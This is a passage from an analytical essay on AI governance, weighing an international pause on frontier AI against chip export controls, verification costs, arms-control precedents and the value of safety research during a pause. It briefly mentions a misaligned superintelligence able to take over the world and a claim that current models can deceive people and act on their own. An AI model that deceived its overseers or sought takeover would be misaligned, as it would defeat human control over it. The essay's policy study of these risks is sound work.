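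Chips remain a source of conflict. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the major disputes the leaders left unresolved.

In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Keeping China short of chips could therefore make an agreement easier to maintain, but it also gives China a reason to refuse one.

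Legislatures may be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow-moving and wants companies to set voluntary standards while they wait for laws. Voluntary standards can come sooner, but the companies that decline to join would still determine *u*.

### Precedents for restraint

People have restrained dangerous technologies before, sometimes by cooperating with their enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals during the Cold War. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Gan observes that the parties to these agreements could check compliance, and that cooperation is easier when there are few parties and they share a large stake. A pause between the United States and China would involve only two parties, and they would share a large stake in it.

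Scientists have also paused research voluntarily. In 1974, prominent biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss the risks, and resumed the work under safety guidelines. The pause was short, and the researchers knew what they wanted to learn from it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a much less encouraging example. It banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. The treaty covered the most important countries but did little to lower *u*, because one of them was cheating and nobody could prove it.

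AI may be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons or ozone-damaging chemicals. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals with substitutes that did the same job, but no substitute offers everything that advanced AI might. Arms control can also tolerate some cheating, since a country with thousands of warheads gains little from hiding ten more, whereas a single secret project that produced superintelligence might be decisive. And once someone has trained a dangerous model, others can copy it, because it is a file.

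Frontier training currently requires thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. This makes it easier to restrict than growing dangerous microbes, which a laboratory can do in equipment with many ordinary uses. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this advantage, but it lasts only while algorithms remain inefficient and chips remain scarce, so they warn against waiting.

Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's military secrets. Inspectors inside AI laboratories could learn about weapons research, or about weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring, so if secrecy matters a great deal, an agreement could become unattractive much sooner than 18.9 months.

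### Lost benefits and concentrated power

An agreement would also deprive people of the benefits of more capable AI. Amodei says he feels urgency partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement they propose would forgo benefits and impose costs on industry. They would let people keep using existing models and would exempt specialised applications such as self-driving cars. This would protect the benefits that AI already provides, but not those that only a more capable general system could offer.

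Whether the loss is worth it depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that careful developers could reduce it without a halt, may reasonably disagree.

Enforcing an agreement would give officials the power to track chips, inspect training runs and watch researchers, which an authoritarian government could use against its opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They recommend narrow powers, openness and shared international control.

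Carlsmith warns against designing institutions around the worst imaginable case, such as an algorithmic breakthrough that lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence that could easily take over the world. Preventing this would require extremely coercive and centralised government. However, he also finds it disturbingly plausible that the alignment problem is extremely hard.

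How strict enforcement must be therefore depends partly on when an agreement begins. As long as dangerous training requires a large data centre, inspectors can leave almost everyone alone. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. If dangerous systems can eventually be trained or run on ordinary computers, even an intrusive agreement may not lower *u* much.

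### Does an agreement only postpone the problem?

A pause doesn't make anyone's AI safe, and developers may be able to do more damage when they resume. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it grows about 1,000-fold in five years. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so developers who went back to their earlier practices could advance about 32 times as fast from the same starting point. A five-year pause would need to restrain this acceleration, either by limiting chip production or by controlling how quickly development resumed.

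Carlsmith accepts that a global pause is only a "waystation", a milestone from which people still need a path to safety, but he also explains how it can be part of that path. In his account, each developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built) and a safety range (the most powerful systems it could build safely). Restraint, such as a pause, keeps the frontier inside the safety range while research extends that range.

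Suppose the best safe design scores 85 and improves by 5 points a year, while the best unsafe system scores 100 and improves by 10. Without an agreement, the gap grows from 15 points to 30 in three years. If an agreement holds unsafe systems at 100, safe ones catch up in three years. Safe systems are still required to be competitive, but the agreement makes it possible for them to meet that requirement.

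The example assumes that safety research continues to make progress when AI capabilities do not. Amodei doubts that this would have been true in 2023, when the first prominent calls for a pause appeared. He compares studying alignment on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two.

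Gan's model is even more optimistic. In it, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it was, so five years would reduce it to about 0.6%. The five-year figure holds only if research stays equally productive throughout. If researchers learned most of what they could from current AI models in the first two years, the remaining three would add much less.

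A pause could also give people time to enhance human abilities. Carlsmith understands the leaders of MIRI to favour a global pause followed by such efforts, perhaps using computer emulations of human brains. Enhanced researchers might solve problems that people today cannot. Enhancement could take a long time, which is one reason the pause might have to last for decades.

Scher and colleagues also want an agreement that can last for decades, because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their possible conditions for ending the halt include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and wide agreement that the methods work for superintelligence. If researchers never met those conditions and governments kept the agreement in force, the result would be Carlsmith's costly non-failure.

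Using a pause for safety research could also help to preserve it. In Gan's example, if both countries commit to matching safety research and can verify that the other is doing it, cooperation remains worthwhile for 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Each country then gains more from the agreement and less from breaking it.
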